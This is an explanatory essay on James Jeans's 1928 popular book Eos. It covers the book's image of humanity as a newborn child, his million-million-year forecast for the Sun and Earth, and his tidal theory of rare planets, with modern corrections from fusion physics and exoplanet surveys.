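# James Jeans's Eos (1928): the long future of humanity and its place in the universe

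## The book and its picture of humanity as a newborn child

*Eos; or, The wider aspects of cosmogony* (1928) is an 88-page popular book by the English mathematical astronomer James Hopwood Jeans (1877–1946). Jeans describes the size and age of the universe as he understood them, and argues that people could still be living on the Earth a million million years from now. By his reckoning, human beings have existed for only about 300,000 years. Nearly all of human history would then lie in the future, and Jeans compares humanity to a baby a few days old.

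Cosmogony is the study of how stars, planets and galaxies formed and how they change. A million million is 10<sup>12</sup>, which English speakers now call a trillion. Jeans liked the longer phrase, but hasty readers could misread it. In July 1928, *Flush of Dawn* in the Auckland Star reported that Jeans expected the Sun to look much the same "a million years hence", which dropped one "million" and made the future a million times too short.

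### Jeans in 1928

Jeans studied mathematics at Trinity College, Cambridge, and first made his name in physics. The Rayleigh–Jeans law, which Lord Rayleigh derived and Jeans corrected, gives the radiation that a hot body should emit at each wavelength if classical physics holds. The law fails completely at short wavelengths. *James Jeans and The Mysterious Universe* (Helsing, 2020) describes how Jeans tried to save the classical theory, gave up, and in 1914 wrote a report that helped persuade British physicists to accept quantum theory. After that he worked mostly on stars.

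Jeans held no university teaching post after 1912, but he was an establishment figure. According to an obituary by the astrophysicist E. A. Milne, reproduced on MacTutor, the Royal Society elected Jeans a Fellow at twenty-eight, and he was one of its honorary Secretaries from 1919 to 1929 and president of the Royal Astronomical Society from 1925 to 1927. He was knighted in 1928, the year of *Eos*.

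Jeans's career also changed direction that year. In 1928 he published his last big treatise, *Astronomy and Cosmogony*, and his last technical paper. From 1929 he wrote for the general public, and *The Mysterious Universe* (1930) sold 70,000 copies in Britain within two months, according to Helsing. *Eos* came earlier, although Milne's list of the popular books mistakenly dates it to 1930. The order matters because Jeans kept adding to his picture of the long future. His comparison with a postage stamp, for example, comes from *The Universe Around Us* (1929).

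### The series and its habits

*Eos* appeared in To-day and To-morrow, a series of small books about the future that C. K. Ogden edited for the London publisher Kegan Paul between 1923 and 1931. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane set the tone with *Daedalus; or, Science and the Future*, which predicted wind power, genetic modification and babies grown in artificial wombs. According to Oxford University Press's *To-Day and To-Morrow* (2019), Bertrand Russell answered him with *Icarus*, a much gloomier warning about where science was heading. Classical titles became the custom, and Jeans named his book after the Greek goddess of the dawn.

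The series ran to 110 volumes, on subjects from wireless to monogamy. Most contributors looked a lifetime or so ahead, though a few took a much longer view, according to Ego Media's *The To-Day and To-Morrow Book Series, 1923–1931*. Jeans looked some fourteen thousand million lifetimes ahead. He was also unusual in already being well known, since many contributors were young and publishing a first book. His volume became one of the series' best-sellers.

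### From lecture to book

Jeans gave the first version of the book as a lecture to the Royal Society of Arts in London on 7 March 1928. *Nature* printed the text as a supplement on 24 March, under the title that later became the book's subtitle. Newspapers took up the image of humanity as a baby, and by 23 April the Waikato Times in New Zealand had summarized the lecture in *Man Still a Babe* (1928).

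Jeans doubled the length of the lecture for the book, adding what he had lacked the time to say in March, as he explains in a foreword dated 12 May 1928 in the Polish translation, *Eos czyli granice astronomji*. He also included part of a lecture on cosmic physics that he had given at the University of London in November 1926. Kegan Paul published the English edition in September 1928 and had reached a sixth impression by February 1931. Dutton's American edition is dated 1929 in the Online Books Page's *More about James Jeans*, which is probably why Routledge gives that year in a modern anthology of the series. The anthology includes *Daedalus* and *Icarus* in full but only an extract from *Eos*. The whole text is in a Routledge reissue by Jeans, Jones and colleagues (2008), in one volume with books on the future of chemistry, physics and prophecy.

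In the foreword, Jeans writes that the series has published many "brilliant flights of imagination", whereas his own book keeps to what science has established and to the inferences that he himself considers proper. He adds that in astronomy the plain truth is stranger than fantasy, so nobody could keep to dry prose even if they wanted to.

The promise deserves some caution because it leaves Jeans to judge which inferences are proper. Milne, who admired him, thought he had a tendency to "over-positiveness in his recapitulations of not fully accepted theories". Several of the "facts" in *Eos* were Jeans's own theories, and other astronomers disputed some of them at the time. On the long future, he does keep the promise in one sense, because he predicts almost nothing about human behaviour, whereas Haldane and Russell wrote about what people might invent and what they might do to each other.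 His forecast concerns the Sun and the Earth, and only a few sentences of it are about humans.

### What the book covers, in order

Jeans starts with humanity's place in time and then turns to the immensity of space, describing the number of stars, how widely they differ in size and brightness, and the state of the atoms inside them. He then takes up the immensity of time, estimating the ages of the stars and asking what fuel could have kept them alight for so long. His answer is the annihilation of matter, in which protons and electrons destroy each other and their whole mass becomes radiation. In the middle of the book, he follows that radiation out into space and concludes that the universe is running down like a clock that nobody winds. The last chapters deal with the birth of stars and planets, and with the small corner of the universe in which life seems possible.

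Jeans added a lot of material for the book. The text in *Nature* had six headings, and the Polish edition has fourteen. To help the reader's imagination, he added that if the faintest known star took the Sun's place, the seas would freeze solid and the air would turn to liquid, while if the brightest did, the Earth would become vapour. He also added some history, including a long quotation from Isaac Newton, who had wondered whether solid bodies might turn into light. A new chapter on where all the starlight goes in the end looks like a reply to a critic, the physicist Oliver Lodge, who had asked that question after the March lecture.

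Both versions end in speculation. On the last page, Jeans wonders whether the child can know that it is awake. He writes that the universe may be a dream and that we may be "brain-cells in the mind of the dreamer".

### The three-day-old child

Jeans carried the passage about the child into the book almost unchanged. He begins it by counting about 10,000 generations in the roughly 300,000 years that separate living people from their ape-like ancestors. The first 9,990 assumed that the Earth stood at the centre of the universe and that the stars were there to light it at night. Only the last ten, at most, have been able to see their existence in anything like its astronomical proportions.

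He compares this with the age of the Earth, which he estimates at about 2,000 million years based on geology and the radioactivity of rocks. On the astronomical scale, humanity is therefore "a new-born babe, with all the unexplored potentialities of babyhood". Until a moment ago it cared only for its cradle and feeding-bottle, but now it is learning to focus its eyes on distant things, and a small part of its brain has begun to wonder what they are.

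To put numbers on the picture, Jeans supposes that the human race will last another 2,000 million years, as long as the Earth has existed already. He shrinks that span to a human life of seventy years. The child has then been born in a house seventy years old, it has seventy years to live, and its present age is:

300,000 ÷ 2,000,000,000 × 70 years = 0.0105 years, or about 3.8 days.

Jeans calls it three days; on his own figures it is nearly four. The scale has a convenient property, which he exploits. Seventy years contain about 2,200 million seconds, so each year of real history takes up about 1.1 seconds of the child's life. The clock in the nursery ticks years where an ordinary clock ticks seconds, and one of its minutes is roughly a human lifetime. The history of astronomy then fits into the last few minutes:

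| Event | Years before 1928 | Exact time on the child's clock | Jeans's wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formation of the Earth | 2,000 million | 70 years | a house seventy years old |
| First human beings | 300,000 | 3.8 days | three days |
| First of the ten generations to know that the Earth is not the centre | about 300 | 5½ minutes | the last few minutes |
| First measurement of the distance to a star | about 90 | 1 minute 39 seconds | a minute and a half |
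| Harlow Shapley's use of pulsating stars to measure much greater distances | about 10 | 11 seconds | ten seconds |
| Edwin Hubble's distances for the farthest visible nebulae (galaxies, in today's language) | about 1 | 1 second | the very last tick |

Jeans changed one of these entries for the book. He gave the Danish astronomer Ejnar Hertzsprung some of the credit for the pulsating-star discovery and moved it back to a little under a quarter of a minute.

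### The gloomy case and the main one

Jeans introduces the seventy years, which stand for 2,000 million, as "a very gloomy view" rather than a forecast, and nothing in the text suggests that he thought humanity was likely to last only that long. He seems to have picked the number because it matches the past age of the Earth and makes the picture neat.

Jeans's real figure is five hundred times larger, a million million years. He expects that the Sun will probably be much as it is today and the Earth will still be going round it, though the year will be a little longer and the climate a good deal colder. The coal, oil and forests will have gone long before. The Earth may support fewer people, and perhaps fewer will want to live on it, but Jeans sees no reason why people should have died out. His calculation rests on the annihilation of matter, which would give the Sun an almost inexhaustible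 supply of fuel.

Humanity at that date would be about three million times as old as it is now (a million million divided by 300,000 is 3.3 million). Jeans jokes that it might also be "three million times as wise", if the thought does not upset the pessimists too much. *Eos* gives no argument that wisdom grows with age, let alone in proportion to it.

Near the end of the text, Jeans corrects the child's life expectancy to match, saying it is "nearer to 70,000 years" than to seventy. On his scale, 70,000 years of the child's life represent two million million real years, twice the figure he gave at the start; a single million million would be 35,000. The difference hardly matters, since Jeans is concerned with orders of magnitude throughout. The effect is clearer if a seventy-year lifespan represents a million million real years. The child is then eleven minutes old, and the ten generations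 who have known roughly where they are in the universe take up less than one second.

"Expectation of life" is a generous term for Jeans's figure. An insurer's life expectancy allows for everything people die of, while Jeans's allows only for the Sun and the Earth's orbit. He has calculated how long the Earth will stay warm enough for people to live on, and *Eos* does not address war, disease or any other way in which humanity might end sooner. Jeans writes that "in all probability" the life ahead of humanity far exceeds the life behind it, but he has examined only the astronomical probability.

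### A sensational moment, and the dawn

Jeans also uses the child to explain what is special about the present. He thinks humanity will make many more discoveries in its maturity and old age, but it can find out only once how big the world outside the cradle is, and it was doing so in the 1920s. His readers could have lived at any time in the child's first three days or in the seventy "long, and possibly tedious" years to come. They happened to live at what may, in some respects, be "the most sensational moment of all" for humanity.

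Jeans has a physical reason for thinking the moment cannot last. In the version of general relativity he accepts, space is finite and curves back on itself, as the surface of the Earth does. Hubble had calculated that it probably extends no more than about a thousand times as far as the most distant nebula then visible. Astronomers had therefore already seen an appreciable part of space, and the picture could not keep growing at the same rate for much longer. If space is much larger than Hubble's estimate, or has no limit, this argument fails and the child has more such shocks to come. Jeans treats the timing as a stroke of luck, but does not ask whether such great luck is a reason to doubt the child's seventy-year lifespan.

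Jeans also uses this image to be modest about his own science. A three-day-old who noticed the world only a minute ago can hardly trust its first ideas about it, and Jeans asks his audience to take his cosmogony as the "first confused gropings of the infant mind". This caution contrasts oddly with the firm tone of the physics that follows, but he states it at the beginning and returns to it at the end.

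The dawn of the title appears late in the book, in the discussion of how planets form. Jeans argues that planets are so rare, and new ones so slow to appear, that a traveller would have to visit millions of millions of stars to find another civilisation as young as ours. In the March lecture he had concluded: "We are standing at the first flush of the dawn of civilisation". For the book, which needed a classical title, he expanded this sentence into a scene. The rosy-fingered goddess paints the sky in constantly changing colours, while on the ground the morning mist clears to uncover one unexpected view after another. Jeans remarks drily that people call this living in an age of progress. Ordinary daylight will follow, and in some remote age an evening that leads into permanent night, but he tells the children of the morning that they need not worry about so distant a sunset. *Flush of Dawn*,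 a July article based only on the *Nature* text, had already taken much the same view: the end of the world was "much too remote to influence anyone's conduct or habits in the present".

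## How Jeans calculated a future of a million million years

When Jeans was born in 1877, physicists gave the Sun at most a few tens of millions of years more. They knew it could not be burning like coal, since a Sun made of coal would be ash within a few thousand years. In 1849 the German physician Robert Mayer had suggested that meteors constantly falling into the Sun kept it hot, but enough meteors to do this for 30 million years would have doubled its mass. Physicists instead accepted Hermann von Helmholtz's theory, from the 1850s, that the Sun shrinks and its gas heats up as it falls inwards. According to Jeans (1929), in *The Universe Around Us*, Lord Kelvin calculated in 1862 that this shrinkage could hardly have supplied more than about 50 million years of past sunlight. A ball of gas can only shrink so far, so the time left was short as well. Kelvin allowed that these limits might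 not hold if the Sun had a source of energy that nobody yet knew about.

Radioactivity looked like the source of the Sun's energy. In 1903 Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde found that radium continuously gives off enough heat to melt more than its own weight of ice every hour. Atoms evidently held far more energy than any chemical fuel. Radioactivity also gave geologists a way to date rocks, because uranium decays into lead at a steady rate. By the 1920s this method suggested that the Earth was about 2,000 million years old, forty times Kelvin's limit, and the Sun had presumably been shining throughout.

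Radioactive elements could not be the Sun's fuel. Jeans calculated that a Sun of pure uranium would give out only half as much energy as the real one. A Sun of pure radium would be more than bright enough, but would last only a few thousand years.

### The ages of the stars

Jeans thought the problem was much worse than the evidence from rocks suggested, because he believed the stars were thousands of times older than the Earth. As stars drift past one another, each pulls the other slightly off course. Jeans knew roughly how heavy the stars are, how fast they move and how far apart they are, so he could calculate how long these small pulls would take to produce a given amount of disorder. He then looked for this disorder in three places.

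One piece of evidence for the stars' great age was their energy of motion, ½*mv*². When molecules of different weights mix in a gas, they collide and exchange energy until heavy and light ones have the same amount on average, so the light ones move faster. Stars should do the same through gravity, but very slowly. In 1922 Frederick Seares of the Mount Wilson Observatory found that they had nearly reached this state. In the figures Jeans prints, white stars of one common type are ten times as heavy as the faint red ones and move at about a third of the speed (24.5 against 77.6 kilometres a second), so their energies are almost equal. To show why this must have taken so long, Jeans pictures the stars as specks of dust more than 200 yards apart, each moving about an inch in five years.

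Double stars gave Jeans a second way to estimate the ages of stars. He believed that the two stars of a close pair start out on nearly circular orbits around each other, and that passing stars gradually pull the orbits out of shape. Wide pairs are easier to disturb, since a passing star can pull much harder on one partner than on the other. Observations of wide pairs agreed with his theory for round and moderately stretched orbits, but astronomers had found only 15 very long, thin orbits where the theory predicted 96. Jeans attributed some of the shortage, perhaps all of it, to the difficulty of detecting such orbits.

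The third clock was the moving cluster, a group of stars, such as the Pleiades, that travel together among other stars. In the lecture text printed in *Nature* (1928), Jeans compares these groups to a flight of swans passing through rooks and starlings. Passing stars should knock the lightest members out of formation first, and the remaining members are unusually heavy, as expected.

All three methods gave an age of about five to ten million million years, and Jeans found the agreement "gratifying and significant". The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three methods assume that only the pull of passing stars produced the pattern. If that assumption is wrong, they can all be wrong.

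### The Sun's loss of mass

Light carries mass away with it, in the amount given by Einstein's equation *E* = *mc*². Jeans calculated that the Sun loses 250 million tons a minute in this way, and modern values confirm it. The Sun gives out 3.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> joules a second, so its loss is:

3.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (3 × 10<sup>8</sup>)² = 4.2 × 10<sup>9</sup> kilograms a second, or about 250 million tonnes a minute.

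That comes to 1.3 × 10<sup>17</sup> kilograms a year. The Sun's mass is 2 × 10<sup>30</sup> kilograms, so at this rate the whole Sun would last 1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup> years, which is Jeans's figure of 15 million million.

If the Sun were only a few thousand million years old, the loss would hardly matter, but over millions of millions of years it is enormous. The young Sun must also have lost mass faster, because heavier stars shine much more brightly. Jeans concluded that only a few hundredweight remain of every ton the Sun had at birth. No known fuel could account for that loss. Jeans notes that when uranium decays into lead, about one part in 4,000 of its mass becomes radiation. If hydrogen could be built up into helium, the fraction would be one part in 130. Explaining the Sun's loss required a process that could use up half its mass or more, perhaps 99 per cent. Jeans had suggested one,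 the annihilation of protons and electrons, in 1904, a year before Einstein's theory showed how much energy a given mass could yield.

Jeans also had evidence from radiation reaching the Earth from space, which was far more penetrating than any from radium. The hardest of it corresponded to about 60 million volts. The making of helium would account for only 30 million, according to the text in *Nature*, so Jeans saw "no possible stopping-place short of the annihilation of matter". Double stars seemed to support his view too. If heavy stars lose mass faster than light ones, the two stars in a pair should become closer in mass as they age. The lighter star had on average 70 per cent of the mass of the other in young, heavy pairs, and 90 per cent in older pairs.

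The obvious alternative was that ordinary atoms release energy when they are hot enough. Jeans rejected this because, by his reckoning, the brightest star then known, S Doradus, was one of the coolest inside, while the very faint Wolf 359 was extremely hot. Brighter stars seemed to be more massive and therefore, he thought, younger. He inferred that the fuel was a special kind of atom, heavier than uranium, which sinks to the centre of a star and gradually disappears. On this view, the Earth contains almost none of it because it came from the Sun's surface. If the average atom on Earth gave out even a ten-thousandth as much energy as the average atom in the Sun, the ground would be too hot to live on.

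### The Sun's past, and a rule that fits it

The book version of *Eos* includes a table of the Sun's past mass, which the lecture did not have. Jeans says only that heavier stars burn their substance much faster, but the table's numbers fit a rule that a star's output rises as the cube of its mass. This is supported by *The Universe Around Us*, which puts the output of a star twice as heavy as the Sun at about eight times the Sun's, and that of a star half as heavy at about an eighth.

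The formula below is a reconstruction and does not appear in *Eos*. Let *k* be the Sun's mass at some past date as a multiple of its present mass, and *T* the 15 million million years for which the present mass would last at the present rate. A Sun of mass *k* loses *k*³/*T* of the present mass each year. Adding up the losses backwards from today gives the time since the Sun had that mass:

*t* = (*T*/2)(1 − 1/*k*²)

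| Sun's mass compared with today | Jeans's date (million million years ago) | Date from the cube rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| 4 times | 7.1 | 7.0 |
| 8 times | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| 16 times | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 32 times | 7.6 | 7.5 |

The match is close, although Jeans probably worked from a curve of observed stars rather than an exact cube rule. For stars six times as heavy as the Sun, he gives an output about a hundred times the Sun's, whereas the cube rule would give 216.

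The formula also shows why Jeans felt able to date the Sun without knowing its original mass. However large *k* is, *t* can never exceed half of *T*, or 7.5 million million years. Very heavy stars lose mass so quickly that starting with an extra ten or twenty Suns' worth adds almost nothing to the age. Jeans settled on seven to eight million million years, which was inside the range the three clocks had given and so looked like a fourth confirmation.

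The same reasoning raised a problem with the heaviest stars. Stars six times as massive as the Sun would halve their mass every 150,000 million years, yet their motions suggested that they were as old as the other stars. Jeans had to suppose that they were cases of "arrested development", and that something had kept them from shining for most of their lives.

### A million million years ahead

*Eos* does not show how Jeans worked out the climate of the distant future, but the same rule can be applied to the future. After a million million years, the Sun would have lost about 6 per cent of its mass, and its weaker gravity would let the Earth drift outwards by about the same percentage. When the mass loss is slow, the length of the year is inversely proportional to the square of the Sun's mass, so the year would be 13 per cent longer, or about 414 days. The Sun would also be dimmer.

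Jeans did publish a forecast of his own a year after *Eos*, and it can be set beside the reconstruction:

| After a million million years | Cube rule | Jeans in 1929 |
|---|---|---|
| Sun's mass | 6% less | 6% less |
| Sun's output | 17% less | 20% less |
| Earth's distance from the Sun | 6% more | 10% more |
| Sunlight reaching the Earth | 27% less | 36% less (implied) |
| Average temperature | about 22 °C lower | about 30 °C lower |

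Most of the disagreement comes from the Earth's distance from the Sun, where Jeans seems to have made a mistake. He says the Earth recedes by about a yard a century, which over a million million years comes to 9 million kilometres, or 6 per cent of its present distance. With this corrected, his own figures give a cooling of about 24 °C.

The year that *Eos* calls "a little longer" would therefore be about seven weeks longer. "Quite a lot colder" is an understatement, because the Earth's average temperature, now about 15 °C, would fall well below freezing on any of these figures. The temperatures in the table also leave out the extra sunlight that a white, frozen planet would reflect. In 1929 Jeans accepted that the seas would be solid ice, but thought that life might adapt over so long a time. He used a million million years as a round number for when the dimming Sun would probably drive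 life off the Earth.

The Sun would still be far from exhausted by then. A star dims as it loses mass, so it loses the rest more slowly. At a steady rate of loss, the Sun would use up all its mass in 15 million million years, but under the cube rule it would still have 58 per cent of its present mass at that point. Jeans's Earth would become too cold for life long before the Sun ran out of fuel.

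### Why nothing refills the Sun

Jeans thought this decline was permanent and applied to the whole universe. In the lecture he compared humanity to polar bears on an iceberg that has broken loose and is melting as it drifts into warmer water. In the book he also compared the universe to a clock that nobody winds.

Jeans used a calculation to answer the many people who hoped that matter lost in one place might form again from radiation somewhere else. If every atom in the universe turned into radiation at once, space would warm to only 11 degrees above absolute zero. The radiation would have to reach about 7.5 million million degrees to turn back into matter, and heating it that much would require destroying some 3 × 10<sup>47</sup> universes like ours. He compares destroying a single universe to dissolving one grain of sugar in the Atlantic and waiting for the ocean to crystallise. He limits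 the claim to present conditions, since he cannot rule out that radiation once turned into matter when the universe was very different.

In *The Universe Around Us*, Jeans based the argument on the second law of thermodynamics. The total amount of energy never changes, but energy spreads out and becomes less useful. In a star, a few powerful flashes become a much larger number of feeble ones on their way to the surface. Once all the energy in the universe has reached its least useful form, nothing more can happen.

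*Eos* treats the Earth as an exception because its atoms are a kind of ash that cannot turn into radiation. The planet would therefore survive, dark and lifeless, after the stars had gone. By 1929 Jeans was less sure of this, and wondered whether every atom would eventually disappear.

### What was wrong with the calculation

The part about energy running down has held up best. The second law still holds, and the thin, cold radiation between the stars does not turn back into atoms. Physicists no longer explain starlight by the annihilation of matter. A proton can annihilate with an antiproton, but not with an electron, and ordinary matter contains practically no antiprotons. Physicists have also looked for protons that decay by themselves and found none. If protons do decay in the ways the most sensitive experiments have searched for, they last on average more than 10<sup>34</sup> years.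 The penetrating radiation from space turned out to be mostly fast-moving atomic nuclei.

The real source of sunlight was the one that Jeans had considered and turned down. In nuclear fusion, four hydrogen nuclei join to form one helium nucleus, and about 0.7 per cent of their mass becomes energy. The physicist Jean Perrin and the astronomer Arthur Eddington had already proposed it, and Jeans calculated that a Sun of pure hydrogen could shine in this way for 100,000 million years. He dismissed the figure as much too short. It was about ten times too long, because the Sun will fuse only the hydrogen near its centre, roughly a tenth of its mass, before it swells into a red giant:

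15 million million years × 0.007 × 0.1 ≈ 10,000 million years.

The Sun has used up a little under half of that. Over the whole period, its light will carry away less than 0.1 per cent of its mass.

Jeans also objected that a star whose fuel depended on temperature would be liable to explode, since extra heat would release more energy and so more heat. But in a star like the Sun, if the centre produces too much energy, the gas expands and cools, and fusion slows down. The size of S Doradus also misled him about how hot such a star is at the centre.

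Jeans's stellar ages were about a thousand times too long because the assumption his estimates shared was wrong. Heavy stars burn out quickly, so the ones we see now are young and still move about as slowly as the gas they formed from. Many light stars are old, so huge gas clouds and the Galaxy's spiral arms have had time to speed them up. The pattern Jeans saw in the speeds was real, but it came mainly from the stars' ages, not from a slow sharing of energy. Double stars can form with stretched orbits, so the shape of an orbit isn't a reliable measure of age either.

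The second edition of *The Universe Around Us* (1930) already included a reason to doubt Jeans's ages. Distant galaxies seemed to be flying apart, and at their present speeds they would have been crowded together only a few thousand million years ago. Jeans admitted that his ages might deserve "caution and perhaps even ... suspicion", but he kept them because much of astronomy, as he understood it, would make no sense without them.

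### A brightening Sun

Fusion also reverses Jeans's forecast for the climate. When four hydrogen nuclei become one helium nucleus, the Sun's core contains fewer particles to hold up the weight of the gas above. The core therefore contracts and gets hotter, which speeds up fusion. The Sun is already about 40 per cent brighter than when it formed, and it brightens by roughly 10 per cent every 1,000 million years. The Earth will become too hot to live on while the Sun still has thousands of millions of years of fuel left.

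A warming climate may threaten plants before it threatens the oceans. Rain and rock remove carbon dioxide from the air faster in warmer conditions, and plants need carbon dioxide to grow. Plants also supply the oxygen that animals breathe. In *The future lifespan of Earth's oxygenated atmosphere*, Kazumi Ozaki and Christopher Reinhard (2021) simulated these changes and found that oxygen will stay above 1 per cent of its present level for another 1,080 million years, give or take 140 million.

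R. J. Graham, Itay Halevy and Dorian Abbot (2024) later reached a more hopeful estimate for plants in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, by re-examining how strongly the removal of carbon dioxide depends on temperature. If the dependence is weak, as some recent data suggest, carbon dioxide declines more slowly and even recovers for a while. Land plants could then last as long as 1,600 to 1,860 million years, until the heat kills them.

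These results put the Earth's habitable future at roughly 1,000 to 1,900 million years, assuming nobody shades the planet, moves it or manages its air. Jeans's million million years is therefore 500 to 1,000 times too long. Even the 2,000 million years he offered as "a very gloomy view" is slightly longer than the highest of these estimates.

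## Why Jeans thought life was a rare accident

According to *Eos*, the Earth exists because another star once nearly hit the Sun. Jeans thought that stars form in huge numbers when spinning clouds of gas flatten and break up, but that almost all of them never have planets. He believed planets form only when two stars pass very close to each other, which hardly ever happens. Since life needs a planet, he concluded that life must be rare too.

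### The passing star

Most nineteenth-century astronomers had followed Pierre-Simon Laplace, who thought that the young Sun shrank, spun faster and shed rings of gas that became the planets. By 1900 this theory had serious problems. A Sun that once spun fast enough to throw off planets should still be spinning fast, but it takes more than three weeks to turn once. Its axis also leans about six degrees from the direction the theory requires. Jeans decided that a star could not produce planets on its own.

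His alternative was the tidal theory, which Helsing dates to 1917. The Moon raises tides in the Earth's oceans, and a passing star would raise far bigger ones in the Sun's gas. If the star came close enough, it would pull a long streamer of gas out of the Sun. The gas would cool and condense into drops, which would become planets. They would circle the Sun in roughly the plane of the other star's path, whichever way the Sun was spinning, so the theory allowed for the tilt of the Sun's axis.

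Jeans calls this origin "reasonably certain" in the lecture. He had some support, at least in England. The newspaper columnist Omega Centauri described the tidal theory as the favourite of English astronomers in *In Starry Skies* (1926).

### One star in 100,000

*Eos* gives Jeans's estimate of how many stars have planets but leaves out the calculation, which is short. The other star must pass within two or three solar radii of the Sun's centre, which is almost a collision. Stars are so thinly scattered that Jeans expected any one of them to hit another only once in 6 × 10<sup>17</sup> years. A sufficiently near miss is perhaps twice as likely as a hit, but not every near miss would leave planets behind, so he put the odds at one planetary system per star every 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> years. He took the average star to be 5 × 10<sup>12</sup> years old. The fraction of stars with planets is then:

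(5 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ÷ (5 × 10<sup>17</sup>) = 1 in 100,000.

Jeans thought that the thousand million stars around the Sun had no more than about 10,000 planetary systems among them, with a new one forming every thousand million years or so. He called the solar system an "astronomical freak", a phrase that reached New Zealand readers in *Wonders of Universe* (1928).

Jeans seems to use the same birth rate when he says that a traveller would have to visit millions of millions of stars to find a civilisation as young as ours. He gives humanity's age as 300,000 years. In that time, a thousand million stars have about one chance in 3,000 of producing a new planetary system, so it would take about three million million stars to produce one. This reasoning assumes that every planetary system develops a civilisation, and on much the same timetable as ours. Jeans gives no reason to think so, and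 soon afterwards he says that there is "no conceivable means of knowing" whether other planetary systems are inhabited.

Jeans overestimated the ages of the stars by a factor of about a thousand, which inflated his estimate of how many have planets. If the stars are only a few billion years old, his method implies that about one in 100 million has planets.

Planetary systems could be rare and still numerous. In Nature, Jeans estimates that the universe contains about 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> stars. If one in 100,000 had planets, there would be 20 million million million planetary systems, although the true total on his theory would be lower because many stars are more thinly scattered than those near the Sun. Time's *Life Beyond Earth* later made a similar point using a much more pessimistic assumption. If only one star in each galaxy had planets, there would still be several hundred million planets.

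### Life on the ashes

Jeans then asks where life could survive. Stars are so hot that even their atoms break up. Nebulae may contain cool solid bodies, but penetrating radiation would probably drench them. Some of this radiation reaches the Earth and, by his account, breaks up several million atoms in each human body every second. He says it may be essential to life, or it may be killing us.

Life also needs the stable ash that does not turn into starlight. This ash floats to the surface of a star, where it is far too hot for life, and cools only if a passing star pulls it out to form planets. Even then, very little of it is suitable for life. Jeans reasons that living things must last for some time and have some freedom to move, which limits them to the narrow range of conditions in which liquids can exist. He adds that there are probably many other requirements about which nobody knows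 anything.

Life therefore occupies "an exceedingly small corner of the universe" and comes at "the end of a chain of by-products". It also seems to run against the general trend, because on Jeans's theory matter changes from complicated atoms to simple ones and finally to radiation, while living things evolve from simple to complicated. He compares life to a sailor climbing the rigging of a sinking ship.

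The argument about ash failed along with the theory of the annihilation of matter, because stars and planets consist of the same ordinary elements. The argument about liquids has lasted much better, and astronomers looking for habitable planets still start with the ones where water could be liquid.

### Dawn on an empty stage

Jeans describes humanity as standing at daybreak, with a million million years ahead of it. Almost alongside this, he writes that our part of the universe is already past the more eventful part of its life, and that what we see is "the burning out of candle-ends on an empty stage". He is answering readers who might hope that planets, too, are only beginning to appear. At the rate he estimates, another million million years would add only about 1,000 planetary systems to the 10,000 already there, and the stars will fade before most of them have planets.

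The pictures of a young humanity and an old universe are compatible because they use different time scales. The time left for the Earth is short compared with the lifetimes Jeans gave the stars, but very long compared with the time humans have existed.

Jeans was partly right about how far the universe has run down. Galaxies now form stars at roughly a tenth of the rate they did 10 billion years ago. But small red stars burn their hydrogen so slowly that they can shine for trillions of years, and many of them have planets.

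### The acorn and the dreamer

Jeans says the universe does not look as if it was designed primarily for life, but he warns readers not to infer too much from this. An oak produces many thousands of acorns, and perhaps one grows into a tree. Looking at all the crushed and rotten acorns around it, that one might decide that the forest is hostile to oaks, or that only a special providence could have saved it. Jeans thinks both conclusions are hasty.

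Jeans does not explain why, but the comparison suggests a good reason. Only an acorn that has grown could wonder about its luck. It would be alive whether someone had protected it or it just happened to be the one in thousands that landed in the right place, so it can't work out from its survival which of these happened.

The doubt on the last page, whether the child is awake, goes further, since it applies to the whole of astronomy. Jeans does not distinguish between the idea that the child has invented everything it sees, so that nothing exists except its own mind, and the idea that the child is only part of someone else's dreaming brain. He calls this "the old question" and offers no evidence for either answer. He had already ended his technical treatise that year with the same image. Milne reprints the passage in *Popular Exposition, 1929–30*, a chapter of his biography of Jeans.

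### The fall of the tidal theory

Rival theories of how planets form persisted. *Life in Other Worlds?* (1933), a newspaper article, mentions astronomers who thought that planets might be drops left over when a star splits in two, or might have condensed directly out of the original chaos. Two objections that the American astronomer Henry Norris Russell raised in 1935 discredited the tidal theory, according to daviddarling.info.

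One objection concerned angular momentum, a measure of turning motion that depends on a body's mass, speed and distance from the centre. The Sun has more than 99 per cent of the solar system's mass but only about 2 per cent of its angular momentum. A star passing close to the Sun might pull out some gas, but it could not give the gas enough sideways motion to orbit as far out as Jupiter, more than a thousand solar radii away. Much the same imbalance had helped to discredit Laplace's theory. Russell also could not see how hot gas from the Sun would condense into planets. In 1939 his student Lyman Spitzer strengthened this objection by showing that the gas would fly apart before gravity could pull it together.

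According to *Manchester Guardian* comments reprinted in *Origin of Planets* (1938), Jeans was still arguing for the passing-star theory, though some objections remained unanswered. In the early 1940s he suggested that the Sun had been much larger when the other star went by. More stars would pass close enough to disturb a larger Sun, so he conceded that planets could be far more common than he had thought.

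Astronomers returned instead to Immanuel Kant's 1755 idea that the Sun and planets formed from one cloud of gas, and Time reported that it was in fashion again. On this view, planets normally form along with stars. According to Lunan (2022), a model by Fred Hoyle and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker suggested in the mid-1950s that planets should be common. The Scottish astronomer Archie Roy was inclined to agree but did not want to risk his reputation by saying so. Kant's idea, much revised, is now the standard account, and astronomers have photographed the planet-forming discs of gas and dust around young stars. The Sun turns slowly because its magnetic field and the gas streaming away from it have carried off most of its spin.

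### Planets are common, but life may not be

NASA's count of confirmed planets around other stars reached 6,000 in September 2025. Astronomers estimate that stars have, on average, at least one planet each. That is at least 100,000 times Jeans's estimate if each of his rare families had one planet, and a somewhat smaller multiple if they had several.

Between 2009 and 2018, the Kepler space telescope observed about 530,000 stars, looking for the slight dimming when a planet crosses in front of its star, and found more than 2,600 planets. At Jeans's rate, only about five of those stars would have had planets, and Kepler would probably have missed them all, because most planets never cross in front of their star as seen from Earth.

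This removes Jeans's main reason for thinking life rare, but it does not show that life is common, because many planets are too hot, too cold or too short of air and water. The Spectator (1940), reviewing a book by the Astronomer Royal, called it rash to guess whether the proportion of habitable planets was a thousandth, a millionth or a billionth. Astronomers can now estimate how many Sun-like stars have a rocky planet at a suitable distance, though their estimates range from a few in a hundred to more than half.

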